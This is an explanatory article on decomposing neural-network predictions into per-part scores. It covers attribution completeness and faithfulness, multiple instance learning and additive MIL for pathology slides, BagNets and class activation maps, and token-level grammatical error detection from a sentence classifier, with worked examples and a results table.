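# Splitting a neural network's prediction into local parts and recombining them

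## What it means to split a prediction into parts

A neural network classifier usually turns an input into a single output, such as a label for a sentence or a diagnosis for a microscope slide. Splitting the prediction means assigning a number to each piece of the input, such as a word or a small region of the slide. Recombining means computing the single output from those numbers. People do this to find the error in a sentence, direct a pathologist to suspicious tissue, or check that a network relies on the tissue and not on how a laboratory stained it. Two bodies of research study this problem using different terms. Explainable AI mostly starts with a trained network and traces its predictions back to the input, while multiple instance learning starts with training data in which only whole collections of items have labels.

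### One sentence, one score

Suppose a classifier is trained on whole sentences, each labeled "correct" or "contains an error". Given "She go to school", it outputs "contains an error" but not where the error is. That output is the global prediction, the network's single output for the whole input.

A classifier bases its label on a number called the logit, which can take any real value. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, interpret such a score as the amount of evidence for or against a class, and the decision depends on whether the score passes a threshold. A two-class classifier converts a logit z to a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, large positive logits give probabilities near 1, and large negative logits give probabilities near 0.

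The share each part receives depends on whether one splits the logit or the probability. Suppose two words each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. Adding the first word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and adding the second raises it from 0.88 to 0.98. The words have equal shares of the logit, but whichever is added first gets a larger share of the probability. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods whose scores add up, take the logit as the quantity to explain in classification. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead define the problem for a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, so a reader needs to know which scale a table of scores uses to interpret it.

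A part is a piece of the input, such as a token in text (a word or word fragment that a language model reads), a patch in a slide image, or a step in a chain of reasoning. A local score is any number that a method assigns to one part. A pooling function combines many local scores, or many vectors, into one, for instance by taking the maximum or the mean.

Label granularity is the level at which people have supplied labels, which may be the whole input, a segment or a single part. It can differ from the level at which one wants predictions. *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (Schmaltz, 2021) uses grammatical error detection to distinguish the combinations of label level and prediction level. A network trained with a label on every token can learn to mark tokens directly. If only sentences are labelled, it can learn to classify sentences, and one may still try to derive token labels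 from it. In this last setting, called zero-shot sequence labelling, the network is trained as a sentence classifier and then used to label tokens.

### Three questions about one word

A local score for the word "go" could indicate how much the word added to the output, whether it is an error, or which labelled examples it resembles.

A part's contribution is the amount it added to the prediction, which is a fact about the network. The local label of "go" is whether the word is an error, which is a fact about English and doesn't depend on the network. Resemblance is how similar the word is to a stored collection of labelled examples.

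A part's contribution to a prediction may not match its local label, even in ordinary cases. Suppose a network looks for grammatical errors by scoring every token and taking the maximum as its logit. In "She go to school with two friend", it scores "go" at 3.0, "friend" at 2.0 and every other token below zero. A threshold at zero on the token scores correctly marks both "go" and "friend" as errors. But "friend" had no effect on this output, because the logit is 3.0 and would still be 3.0 if the writer corrected the word to "friends" and the other scores didn't change. An editor who used a map of contributions as a list of errors would therefore miss "friend".

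A score can also be wrong as a local label but right as a contribution to the prediction. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Sundararajan and colleagues found that their method gave credit to pixels on the leaf. Those scores are wrong as local labels because a leaf is not a butterfly, but they may be right as contributions because a network can use the surroundings to recognise the insect. Some parts have no local label at all. *A snapshot on nonstandard supervised learning problems* (2018) gives the example of the class "beach", which fits an image with water and sand in it but neither the water nor the sand alone.

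Measuring resemblance also requires a stored set of tokens to compare against. Schmaltz built one, called a support set, from the tokens of labelled sentences and the vectors that the network computed for them. For a new token, one searches the support set for the closest vector, and the token stored with that vector is the exemplar. For "go" in "She go to school", a good exemplar might be "walk" from "He walk home". How informative the match is again depends on label granularity. If people labelled only sentences, the exemplar has only the label of its sentence, and one must infer whether "walk" itself was the error. A close match also doesn't show how much "go" added to the logit.

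The questions are easy to confuse because one number is often used to answer several of them. In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) pooled the vectors of image patches by a weighted average, with weights learned by a small network. They presented the weights as insight into each patch's contribution, and they also hoped that high weights would fall on patches whose own label is positive. These are separate claims, and either can be false while the other is true. The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show that a patch counted against the outcome. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) accordingly requires a method to identify both the key parts and the outcome each one supports. More recent evidence also weakens the first claim about attention weights. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji,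 Hense and colleagues (2026) studied ten slide-image datasets and found that attention heatmaps misrepresented the model's strategy in almost all cases.

### Completeness, faithfulness and plausibility

If contributions are shares of the output, they ought to add up to it. Write f(x) for the network's output on input x, f(x′) for its output on some reference input x′ (the baseline), and φᵢ for the contribution of part i. Completeness is the property that

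φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for using a baseline because people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. To represent that absence, the baseline can be a black image in object recognition or a vector of zeros for text. When the baseline output is close to zero, the contributions add up to approximately the output itself. Sarpong and Commey note that this summation property is called "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in some of the explanation literature.

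Completeness rules out some splits. In the sentence with two errors, one could score each word by how much the logit drops when that word is corrected. "Go" would score 1.0, because the logit drops from 3.0 to 2.0, and "friend" would score 0. This split fails because the scores sum to 1.0, while the logit was 3.0. Two other splits do add up if the logit without either error is 0. One gives the whole 3.0 to "go", which has the larger effect on its own. The other is the Shapley value, which averages what each word adds to the logit over every order of adding the words. "Go" adds 3.0 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes after "friend", so it gets 2.0. "Friend" adds 2.0 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after "go", so it gets 1.0. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with a minimum in place of the maximum, and concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat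 subjective".

The split also depends on the baseline. In "She go to school", "go" is wrong only because the subject is "She"; "They go to school" is fine. Sarpong and Commey study the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), which has this structure if x₁ = 1 means that the subject is "she" and x₂ = 1 means that the verb is "go". Against a baseline of (0, 0), with neither word in place, the usual complete methods assign half of the output to each word. Against (1, 0), which amounts to comparing the sentence with "She goes to school", they assign all of it to "go". Both splits are valid for the comparison they make. A teacher would underline the verb, which agrees with the second split, but the mathematics does not favour that baseline.

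Completeness is a fairly weak guarantee, because dividing the output equally among all the words also satisfies it, whatever the network did. A more desirable property is faithfulness, which is how well the local scores agree with what the network computed. Plausibility is how well the scores agree with human labels of the parts or, more loosely, how convincing people find them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two strictly separate. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

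They concluded from this that human labels have no place in a test of faithfulness, since people label what a model should have used. This rule is sound for contributions but should not be applied to local labels. If someone offers token scores as a detector of grammatical errors, comparing the scores with a teacher's marks is the right test, and it measures the detector's accuracy.

Jacovi and Goldberg also expected that no method would be faithful everywhere, and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree for a given model, task or region of inputs. Faithfulness is still hard to measure because nobody can observe a network's "reasoning" directly. Researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

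### When only the whole has a label

Pathology slides are the standard example of learning about parts from labels on wholes. A digital slide is far too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into patches, typically more than 1,000 and often more than 10,000 (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024, *xMIL*). The hospital record has one diagnosis for the slide and none for the patches. Training on data labeled this way is called multiple instance learning (MIL). In MIL, the set of parts is a "bag" and each part is an "instance".

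To learn anything about patches from a slide's diagnosis, one needs an assumption that connects them. The standard MIL assumption is that a set is positive exactly when at least one of its parts is positive. A slide is cancerous if any patch is. With yₖ = 1 for a cancerous patch, yₖ = 0 for a healthy one and Y for the slide, Ilse and colleagues write it as

Y = max(y₁, …, y_K).

A label for a whole input can give more information about its parts in one class than in another. According to *Multi-scale Domain-adversarial Multiple-instance CNN for Cancer Subtype Classification with Unannotated Histopathological Images* (2020), slides from patients with malignant disease contain both malignant and benign patches, while slides from benign cases contain only benign ones. A benign label therefore applies to every patch on the slide, but a malignant label only guarantees that at least one patch is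 malignant, without identifying which. Similarly, every word of a correct sentence is correct, but an incorrect sentence may have only one wrong word.

A network can classify slides well and patches poorly, or the reverse. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) explains both cases. Once a classifier has found one positive part in a positive set, its other mistakes in that set don't change the set's label, so a network that finds only one of fifty cancerous patches still labels the slide correctly. A patch classifier that errs on 1% of the patches in every healthy slide is right about 99% of healthy patches, but it labels every healthy slide cancerous because one positive patch is enough. The paper's review of earlier comparisons found that the best classifier of sets was rarely the best classifier of parts. Good accuracy on whole inputs is therefore no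 evidence that the local labels are good, though people often treat it as such.

The assumption fails for many tasks. In an example from the same survey, one car is not enough to make a traffic jam. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) cites a scoring system for bowel biopsies in which a score of 2 requires a type of white blood cell to have infiltrated more than half of the crypts (small glands in the bowel wall), with no ulceration or damage to the lining. No single patch could establish that score. The paper considers two looser rules. One requires each of several kinds of part to occur at least once, and the other requires each to occur at least a set number of times.

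Hense and colleagues dropped labels for parts altogether. They instead give each patch an evidence score, which is positive if the patch supports the slide's label and negative if it counts against it. The score may depend on the other patches. For one slide, a model wrongly predicted that a head and neck tumour was free of human papillomavirus. The scores showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and a larger amount of evidence against it inside. These scores describe how each patch moved the prediction, even though there may be no true answer to whether an individual patch is virus-positive.

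### What to decide, and in what order

The user's question should be settled first because it determines what counts as a correct score. Someone debugging a network wants contributions and should judge them by faithfulness. Someone who wants errors underlined needs local labels and should judge them against human annotations of the parts. An auditor who has to justify an individual decision by precedent may care more about exemplars than about contributions or local labels.

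The choice of method then depends on whether anyone can retrain the network. If not, the remaining option is post-hoc explanation, which Samek and colleagues describe as taking a model, typically the best-performing one, and analysing it in a second step. If retraining is possible, one can build the network so that local scores are part of its computation. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) does this for slides and reports accuracy comparable to that of leading models on two datasets. A middle course is to leave the original network unchanged and train new parameters on top of it, as Schmaltz did by adding about 6.6 million parameters to a language model of 340 million. A network built for interpretation still needs testing. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify,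 and they use attention as a cautionary example.

Ordinary supervised training can produce local labels if every part of the training inputs is labelled. When only whole inputs are labelled, local labels have to come from splitting the global prediction, and their quality is unknown until someone checks. A small number of labelled parts is useful even then. Schmaltz used 1,000 token-labelled sentences in some experiments just to set the threshold above which a token counts as an error. If the budget allows no more than that, it is probably better to keep some of them for evaluation than to use them all for the threshold, because accuracy on whole inputs reveals little about accuracy on the parts.

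The last choice is how to use what is known about the parts, because the other choices determine where that knowledge can enter. Grammatical errors are rare, so even a faulty sentence should contain some correct words. Schmaltz used this in a training penalty that pushes the lowest token score in every sentence below zero, and the highest above zero only if the sentence has an error. For slides, one cancerous patch is enough to make the whole slide cancerous, which supports pooling by the maximum. Pooling the bowel biopsies this way would be a mistake, because their score depends on how many crypts are infiltrated, and the maximum would let a single crypt decide it.

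## Networks whose output is a sum of local scores

A network satisfies completeness by construction if it first gives every part a score and then adds the scores. Nobody has to split the output afterwards. With s(xᵢ) for the score of part xᵢ, the logit is

f(x) = s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ),

and s(xᵢ) is the contribution of part i against a baseline with no parts and an output of 0. This formula imposes two conditions. The last step must be a plain sum, and each score must depend on its own part alone. Many networks meet the first condition, or come close to it, and fail the second.

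### Swapping the average and the linear layer

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image and produces a grid of vectors, one for each location. Many such networks then average the vectors and apply a linear layer, which multiplies each entry by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. A weighted sum of averages equals the average of weighted sums, so

w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)]/n.

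The left side averages first and then scores, as the network does, while the right side scores each location and then averages. The results are equal, so location i contributes exactly w · hᵢ/n to the logit. The remaining term, b, does not belong to any location.

Suppose two locations have vectors (2, 0) and (0, 4), and the weights are (1, −0.5) with no constant. The average vector is (1, 2), so the logit is 1 − 1 = 0. Scoring each location before averaging gives 2 and −2, which also average to 0, but we can now see that strong evidence for the class at one location cancelled equally strong evidence against it at the other. Scoring and averaging can no longer be swapped if a non-linear step comes between the average and the output.

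Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this identity to make class activation maps. They took three well-known image classifiers, removed the fully connected layers that came after the convolutions, and put average pooling and a single linear layer in their place. The map for class c at location (x, y) is

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y),

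where fₖ is the activation of unit k and wₖᶜ is its weight for class c. The values of the map add up to the class score, with the constant b set to zero. Each class has its own map of the same picture. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map highlighted the rounded top and the "palace" map highlighted the flat lower part.

The change reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the network's five best guesses, rose from 11.3% to 13.2% for GoogLeNet and from 19.5% to 26.3% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to the modified AlexNet lowered its error to 20.9%.

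In return, the networks could locate objects without being trained on bounding boxes. Zhou and colleagues kept the region where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With some hand-tuning of the boxes, top-5 error for naming and locating the object was 37.1%, against 34.2% for an AlexNet and 26.7% for a GoogLeNet, both trained on boxes. Pooling by the maximum classified about as well as averaging but located objects slightly worse (45.3% error against 43.0%, before the hand-tuning), probably because one strong location is enough to produce a high maximum.

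These experiments test the maps' plausibility by checking whether they highlight the object. Algebra guarantees that the local scores sum exactly to the network's output, whichever regions the maps highlight.

### Scoring small image patches separately

Class activation maps fail the second condition because, by the last layers of a deep network, the vector at one location depends on much or all of the image. Brendel and Bethge (2019) raised this objection in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* and built a family of networks, the BagNets, that avoids the problem.

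They started from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which take their input from a single location. As a result, each final vector of 2,048 numbers depends only on a patch of q × q pixels in the 224 × 224 image, where q is 9, 17 or 33. A linear classifier turns each vector into a logit for every class, and the network averages the logits over all the patches. The average is the same whatever order the patches are in, so the prediction doesn't depend on where each patch was.

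BagNets were surprisingly accurate despite this restriction. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image area, top-5 accuracy was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area, it was 87.6%. Zhou and colleagues measured 88.6% for the unmodified VGGnet, although the two evaluations may differ in detail. BagNets' logits also correlated with those of VGG-16, a version of VGGnet, at 0.70, 0.79 and 0.88 for patch widths of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. BagNets were slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink the image less on its way through the layers.

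Exact patch scores make mistakes easy to trace. One photograph of a cleaver was classified as "granny smith" because of the green, apple-like edges of some cucumber pieces. Evidence for "tench", a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, since people photograph the fish while holding it up. The scores correctly measure what the fingers contributed to the prediction, and they show a shortcut that accuracy figures would not.

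A network of this kind also makes mistakes that no map can correct. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. The model adds up the scores from the wheel patches and cannot detect that the frame is missing.

### Attention weights are not contributions

The pooling step can prevent an exact sum of local scores in pathology networks, even though slides come already cut into patches and software usually encodes each patch separately, which makes exact sums look easier to get. Ilse and colleagues distinguished multiple instance networks that score each part and pool the scores from those that pool the parts' vectors and score the result. They chose to pool vectors, following earlier work that had found it better for classifying whole sets. The parts have no known labels, so a classifier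 of parts may learn badly and pass its errors on to the total.

Their attention-based MIL computes

g(a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ), with aᵢ = exp(uᵢ)/[exp(u₁) + … + exp(uₙ)],

where hᵢ is the vector of patch i, uᵢ is a relevance number that a small network computes from hᵢ, and g is the classifier that turns the pooled vector into a logit. The weights aᵢ are positive and sum to 1. Ilse and colleagues were careful to call them only a "proxy" for part scores, but much of the pathology literature went on to print them as heatmaps.

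Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, moved the sum outside the classifier:

g(a₁h₁) + … + g(aₙhₙ).

Each patch now has its own score for every class, positive or negative, and the scores add up to the logits.

If g is linear and has no constant term, the two formulas agree, by the same swap as in class activation maps. A patch's contribution is then its attention weight times the logit it would have alone. Suppose a slide has two patches with attention 0.8 and 0.2 and patch logits 0.1 and 3.0. The contributions are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.60, and the slide's logit is 0.68. The second patch supplies 88% of the logit, but an attention heatmap would show the first patch as four times as important.

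The weights also don't distinguish between classes or show whether a region counts for or against a diagnosis, which can mislead a pathologist. Javed and colleagues give the example of benign tissue that looks like cancer. A model may need to weight this tissue heavily as evidence against malignancy, and a heatmap of the weights would then direct a pathologist to it by showing it in the same colour as a tumour.

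If g is non-linear, the two formulas describe different models. For example, let g(z) = max(0, z − 1) and let two patches have weighted values of 0.8 and 0.7, treated as single numbers for simplicity. Attention-based MIL outputs g(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.5, while Additive MIL outputs g(0.8) + g(0.7) = 0. Attention-based MIL can respond to a combination of two moderate findings, but then there is no obvious way to divide the 0.5 between them. Additive MIL avoids this problem because it cannot respond to the combination.

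Even when the contributions add up exactly to the output, a patch's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. The weights sum to 1, so each one depends on all the patches. In the example with contributions of 0.08 and 0.60, deleting the first patch raises the second patch's weight from 0.2 to 1 and the logit from 0.68 to 3.0. The first patch was therefore lowering the output by 2.32, even though its contribution was small and positive.

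Javed and colleagues state a theorem that their scores are proportional to Shapley values. This is correct if the weights stay fixed as patches are added or removed. If the model recomputes the weights for each subset, as it would on a real slide with patches missing, the Shapley values in this example are −1.11 and 1.79. They still sum to 0.68, but the first patch's contribution is now negative. The additive scores therefore measure what each patch added given the weights. Finding out what would happen without a patch requires removing it and running the model again.

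### Accuracy and heatmaps under the additive constraint

Javed and colleagues compared the two designs on three public slide collections. Camelyon16 is for detecting breast cancer metastases, and the other two are for distinguishing subtypes of lung and kidney cancer. In *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning*, Afonso, Bhawsar and colleagues (2024) later tried both designs on detecting tumours in lung slides and on a harder task, predicting from breast cancer slides whether the tumour has a TP53 gene mutation. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive slide above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). For the kidney data, which has three subtypes, the AUC is averaged over the classes.

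| Task | Source | Attention-based MIL | Additive MIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer metastasis | Javed and colleagues | 0.750 | 0.846 |
| Lung cancer subtype | Javed and colleagues | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Kidney cancer subtype | Javed and colleagues | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Lung tumour detection | Afonso and colleagues | 0.971 | 0.955 |
| TP53 mutation, 5× magnification | Afonso and colleagues | 0.605 | 0.575 |
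| TP53 mutation, 10× magnification | Afonso and colleagues | 0.711 | 0.624 |
| TP53 mutation, 20× magnification | Afonso and colleagues | 0.704 | 0.624 |

There is some reason to doubt the large gain on metastases. Accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.830, a difference of about seven of the 129 test slides, and Javed and colleagues report no error bars. They suggest that the constraint reduces overfitting on small datasets. That may be right, but on the same slides the constraint slightly lowered the AUC of a model that used plain averaging, from 0.707 to 0.687. It is safer to conclude that additivity does little harm to performance on these three tasks.

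In contrast, the additive model scored lower than the non-additive one on mutations. Afonso and colleagues averaged over five random splits, and the gap at 10× magnification was 0.087, about twice the standard deviation of either model. The two models also computed attention differently, which could have affected the gap, but it remained when the researchers trained a third model with an additive output and the non-additive model's attention layer. This third model scored 0.963 on tumour detection, close to the 0.971 of attention-based MIL, but only 0.547 and 0.642 on mutations at 10× and 20×.

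Tumour detection and mutation prediction plausibly differ in how much the patches depend on each other. One patch of tumour is enough to show that a slide contains tumour. Hense and colleagues argue that a mutation may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, and that a model may have to consider all of them together. Javed and colleagues conceded that their constraint makes models less expressive but said they had found no practical case where this mattered. The TP53 results appear to show such a case, although the data were noisy because the bags were random samples of patches and every slide from a patient with the mutation counted as positive.

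There is modest evidence that additive scores locate tumours better than attention, though neither produces a map accurate enough to outline a tumour unaided. Javed and colleagues tested both on the Camelyon16 test slides, where a pathologist had outlined all the cancer, which often covers less than 1% of the tissue. They took both heatmaps from the same additive model, so a difference in classification accuracy could not explain the result. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a map finds most of the cancer with few false alarms, was 0.42 for the additive scores and 0.36 for attention. F1, which combines missed cancer and false alarms into one number, was 0.47 for the additive scores and 0.43 for attention at the best threshold for each map.

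*DTFD-MIL* (2022), a slide classifier, offers a similar comparison on a handful of examples. It derives a class probability for each patch from an attention-based model and finds that these probabilities mark tumour more consistently than the attention weights do. On healthy slides, the attention maps always had strong false positives. Part of the reason is surely that people usually rescale the weights on each slide to run from 0 to 1, so some patch on every healthy slide gets the maximum colour.

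Additive maps have been more convincing as a debugging tool. In one benign slide that the model classified as malignant, attention didn't help explain the error, while the additive scores highlighted germinal centres, the sites in lymph nodes where immune cells multiply. Javed and colleagues found the same confusion in several other slides, so a developer could see what kind of training data to add.

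However, two exact maps can disagree about the same slide. In the tumour task, the original additive model of Afonso and colleagues gave most patches positive scores. Their variant gave positive scores to only a small portion, although the two models had similar AUCs and differed only in the attention layer. Each map is correct for its own model, but no pathologist checked either, so nobody knows which one shows where the tumour is.

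Later pathology papers mostly accept that additive scores are exact but criticize them for explaining too little. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) describes Additive MIL as one of only two inherently interpretable slide classifiers known at the time, but objects that its heatmaps give users limited insight because they highlight a region without naming what is in it. The other classifier, *SI-MIL* (2023), maps measured tissue properties linearly to the output, so its scores correspond to properties a pathologist can name, but it inherits the mistakes of the software that finds and classifies the cell nuclei. Sun and colleagues pursue the same goal with prototypes built from learned concepts.

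Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Symb-xMIL*, object that heatmaps do not explain how a model combines evidence from different regions, and they measure how well the model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read. The objection is weaker for Additive MIL, which adds the regions' scores, at least if the attention weights are taken as given. It matters for non-additive models, in which one finding changes the meaning of another.

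Another complaint is that users may have to look at too many patches. *GCE-MIL* (Li and Su, 2026) found that keeping only the patches selected by attention lowered macro-F1, an average of F1 over the classes, by 0.078, while removing those patches barely changed the prediction. The paper trains models directly for evidence that is sufficient and necessary, and reports an average gain of 0.024 in macro-F1 across 81 combinations of model and dataset. An exact sum would not solve this problem by itself, because a logit of 3.0 might consist of 3,000 contributions of 0.001, and no short list of patches would account for it.

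### When a vector already contains its surroundings

Suppose two patches carry evidence of 3 and 0, and the network adds them to get 3. If a layer before the sum replaced each value with the average of the two, the scores would be 1.5 and 1.5. If it swapped the values instead, the scores would be 0 and 3, and the empty patch would get all the credit. The total is 3 in both cases, so checking completeness, which concerns only the last step, would not reveal either change. The vectors' scores give an exact sum over parts of the input only if each vector depends only on its own part.

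For this reason, "local" means something different in each of these designs. A BagNet score belongs to a square at most 33 pixels wide, and the sum over squares is exact. But the squares overlap and the network is non-linear inside them, so the sum doesn't determine how much a single pixel contributed. Each value in a class activation map belongs to a vector that may depend on the whole image, even though the map can look equally sharp when enlarged to the image's size. Additive MIL lies in between if the encoder processes one patch at a time, because the vectors are then local and other patches affect a score only through the shared attention weights.

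A network with an additive output can still mix information between patches in earlier layers. TransMIL, a slide classifier based on the transformer architecture, lets every patch influence the vector of every other patch. Javed and colleagues gave it an additive output as well and obtained AUCs of 0.844, 0.934 and 0.986 on their three tasks, compared with 0.846, 0.941 and 0.983 for Additive MIL without the transformer. The mixing improved essentially nothing on these tasks, and it removed the guarantee that a patch's score describes that patch.

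Other tasks need context. Hense and colleagues note that a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma can look too similar to tell apart from one patch. *CAPRMIL* (2025) mixes context into the patch vectors first and finds that simple pooling then performs as well as more elaborate methods. This supports using a simple sum at the end, but it makes the terms of that sum harder to read as facts about individual patches, because the patches interact in the encoder and the sum doesn't show those interactions.

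Brendel and Bethge measured how far existing networks depart from a sum of local scores. They masked well-separated image patches one at a time, added up the changes in the logit, and compared the total with the change from masking all the patches at once. In a BagNet the two are equal if the masked patches are more than q pixels apart. In VGG-16 they were close for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16 also kept 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1%, on images scrambled into textures that people find hard to recognise. A sum over small patches therefore describes VGG-16 fairly well, but it is less accurate for deeper and better-performing networks, which showed stronger interactions between patches.

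When the network cannot mix information between parts, each score can be checked by examining its part alone, but the network can learn only from what is visible in each part separately. How much accuracy this loses depends on the size of the parts, and an easy first step is to enlarge them until a specialist could judge one without seeing the rest. If accuracy still falls well short of an unrestricted model's, as it did for TP53, the label probably depends on relations between parts, and a sum of separate scores is the wrong model for it.

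Restricting a network to local scores rarely works for language. A network that scored each word separately would give "go" the same score in "She go to school" and "They go to school", so it could not find the error. Scoring pairs of neighbouring words would catch this error but miss the one in "The girl who lives near us go to school". Language models mix context from the first layers onwards, so the vector for "go" carries information about "She". This makes a score computed from that vector a poor measure of what "go" contributed by itself, but the mixing helps when the goal is to underline the error.

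## Token labels from a classifier trained on whole sentences

Schmaltz trained a small layer on a language model's contextual vectors to classify whole sentences, then traced each sentence's score back to its tokens to find errors. An older method trains an attention layer inside a sentence classifier and uses the attention weights as token labels. Neither method needs word-level labels for training. But sentence-level training doesn't guarantee that the token labels are correct, so researchers test them on texts where people have marked the errors word by word.

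### Tracing the sentence score back to its tokens

BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in missing words, computes a vector for every token in each of its layers. Schmaltz kept BERT frozen, so training did not change its parameters. For each token, the classifier takes BERT's vectors from the top four layers and appends a word embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the word occurs, for a total of 4,396 numbers.

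The new layer has 1,000 filters of width one, so each filter takes in one token at a time. The filter multiplies the token's 4,396 numbers by its own weights and adds up the products and a constant, which gives one number per token. A ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling keeps only each filter's largest value in the sentence. That leaves 1,000 numbers, however long the sentence is. A linear layer turns them into a score for "correct" and a score for "contains an error", and the logit is the error score minus the "correct" score.

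Above BERT, tokens meet only in the max-pooling, and each number that survives it came from one identifiable token. Write gₘ for the surviving value of filter m and nₘ for the position it came from. Let wₘ be the filter's weight for "error" minus its weight for "correct", and let b be the same difference between the two constants of the linear layer, known as biases. The sentence logit is

z = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_M g_M + b,

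and the score of token n is

sₙ = Σₘ wₘ gₘ [nₘ = n] + b,

where the bracket equals 1 if filter m's largest value came from token n and 0 otherwise. A token counts as an error if its score is above zero.

Here is a version with three filters instead of 1,000, and with b = −0.5:

| | She | go | to | school | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Filter 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
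| Filter 3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Token score | −0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −1.3 | |

Filters 1 and 3 are largest at "go", and filter 2 is largest at "school". Max-pooling keeps 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5, so the logit is 2.0 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.3, which gives a probability of 0.79 that the sentence contains an error. The score for "go" is the sum of the terms from filters 1 and 3 and the bias, 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 2.1. The score for "school" is the sum of the negative term from filter 2 and the bias, −0.8 − 0.5 = −1.3. No filter is largest at either of the other two words, so each scores only the bias, −0.5. Only "go" scores above zero, so the method correctly underlines it.

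Each filter has its own maximum, so several words can affect the logit. This is better than taking a single maximum over token scores, which would let "go" hide a second error elsewhere in the sentence. However, "to" has values of 0.3 and 0.6 on the two filters that indicate errors, and neither contributes to its score because "go" has a higher value on both. If a sentence contains two similar mistakes, the weaker one may not have the highest value on any filter and so go unmarked.

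For the same reason, a traced contribution can differ from the effect of deleting the word. If we deleted "go" and the other filter values stayed the same, "to" would have the highest value in filters 1 and 3, and the logit would fall to 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.24 − 0.5 = −0.76. That is a drop of 2.06, whereas the traced contribution of "go" is 2.6 before the bias. In a real sentence the other values would also change, because BERT would compute new vectors for the remaining words.

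### Counting the bias once or once per token

The four token scores add up to −0.2, although the logit is 1.3, because the bias is counted once in the logit but four times in the token scores. Without the bias, the contributions are 0, 2.6, 0 and −0.8, which sum to 1.8, and adding the bias of −0.5 once gives 1.3. These bias-free contributions satisfy completeness against a baseline in which every filter outputs zero. In general, the scores of N tokens add up to z + (N − 1)b, where z is the logit and b is the bias. With the same bias, the scores of a 30-word sentence would add up to 14.5 less than the logit, so it is better to leave the bias out when the scores are meant to be shares of the output.

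Keeping the bias is useful for labeling tokens because sₙ is then the logit that the linear layer would give if only token n's surviving values remained and all the others were zero. For "go", keeping 2.0 and 1.5 and dropping the 1.0 for "school" gives 2.1. The same cut-off therefore applies to tokens and sentences. However, a word that wins no filter scores b, so if training produced a positive b, the method would mark every such word as an error.

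The bias is also easy to adjust afterwards. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification*, applied the decomposition to hospital discharge summaries, which are labelled only with diagnosis codes for the whole document. All codes share the same filters, but each has its own weights, so the same filter value can count towards one diagnosis and against another. They suggest letting clinicians shift the bias with a slider, either to mark more words and miss fewer relevant ones or to mark fewer words and reduce false alarms.

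Token labels and the sentence label can contradict each other. With a bias of −0.5, four tokens that each contribute 0.3 give a sentence logit of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the sentence counts as faulty, but each token scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and none counts as an error. If two tokens instead contribute 1.0 and −0.8, the sentence logit is −0.3 and the first token scores 0.5, so that token counts as an error in a sentence that doesn't count as faulty. Sentence-level training allows both outcomes. Schmaltz's penalty on the lowest and highest token scores discourages such contradictions during training.

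Bias-free contributions can also be used to describe a collection of documents. Schmaltz sums them over phrases of one to five words and ranks the phrases by their total or average contribution to each class. The ranking for a class uses only documents that the model assigns to that class. Including the bias would not help, because it is the same for every token and would only favour or penalise longer phrases.

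### Filters that span several words

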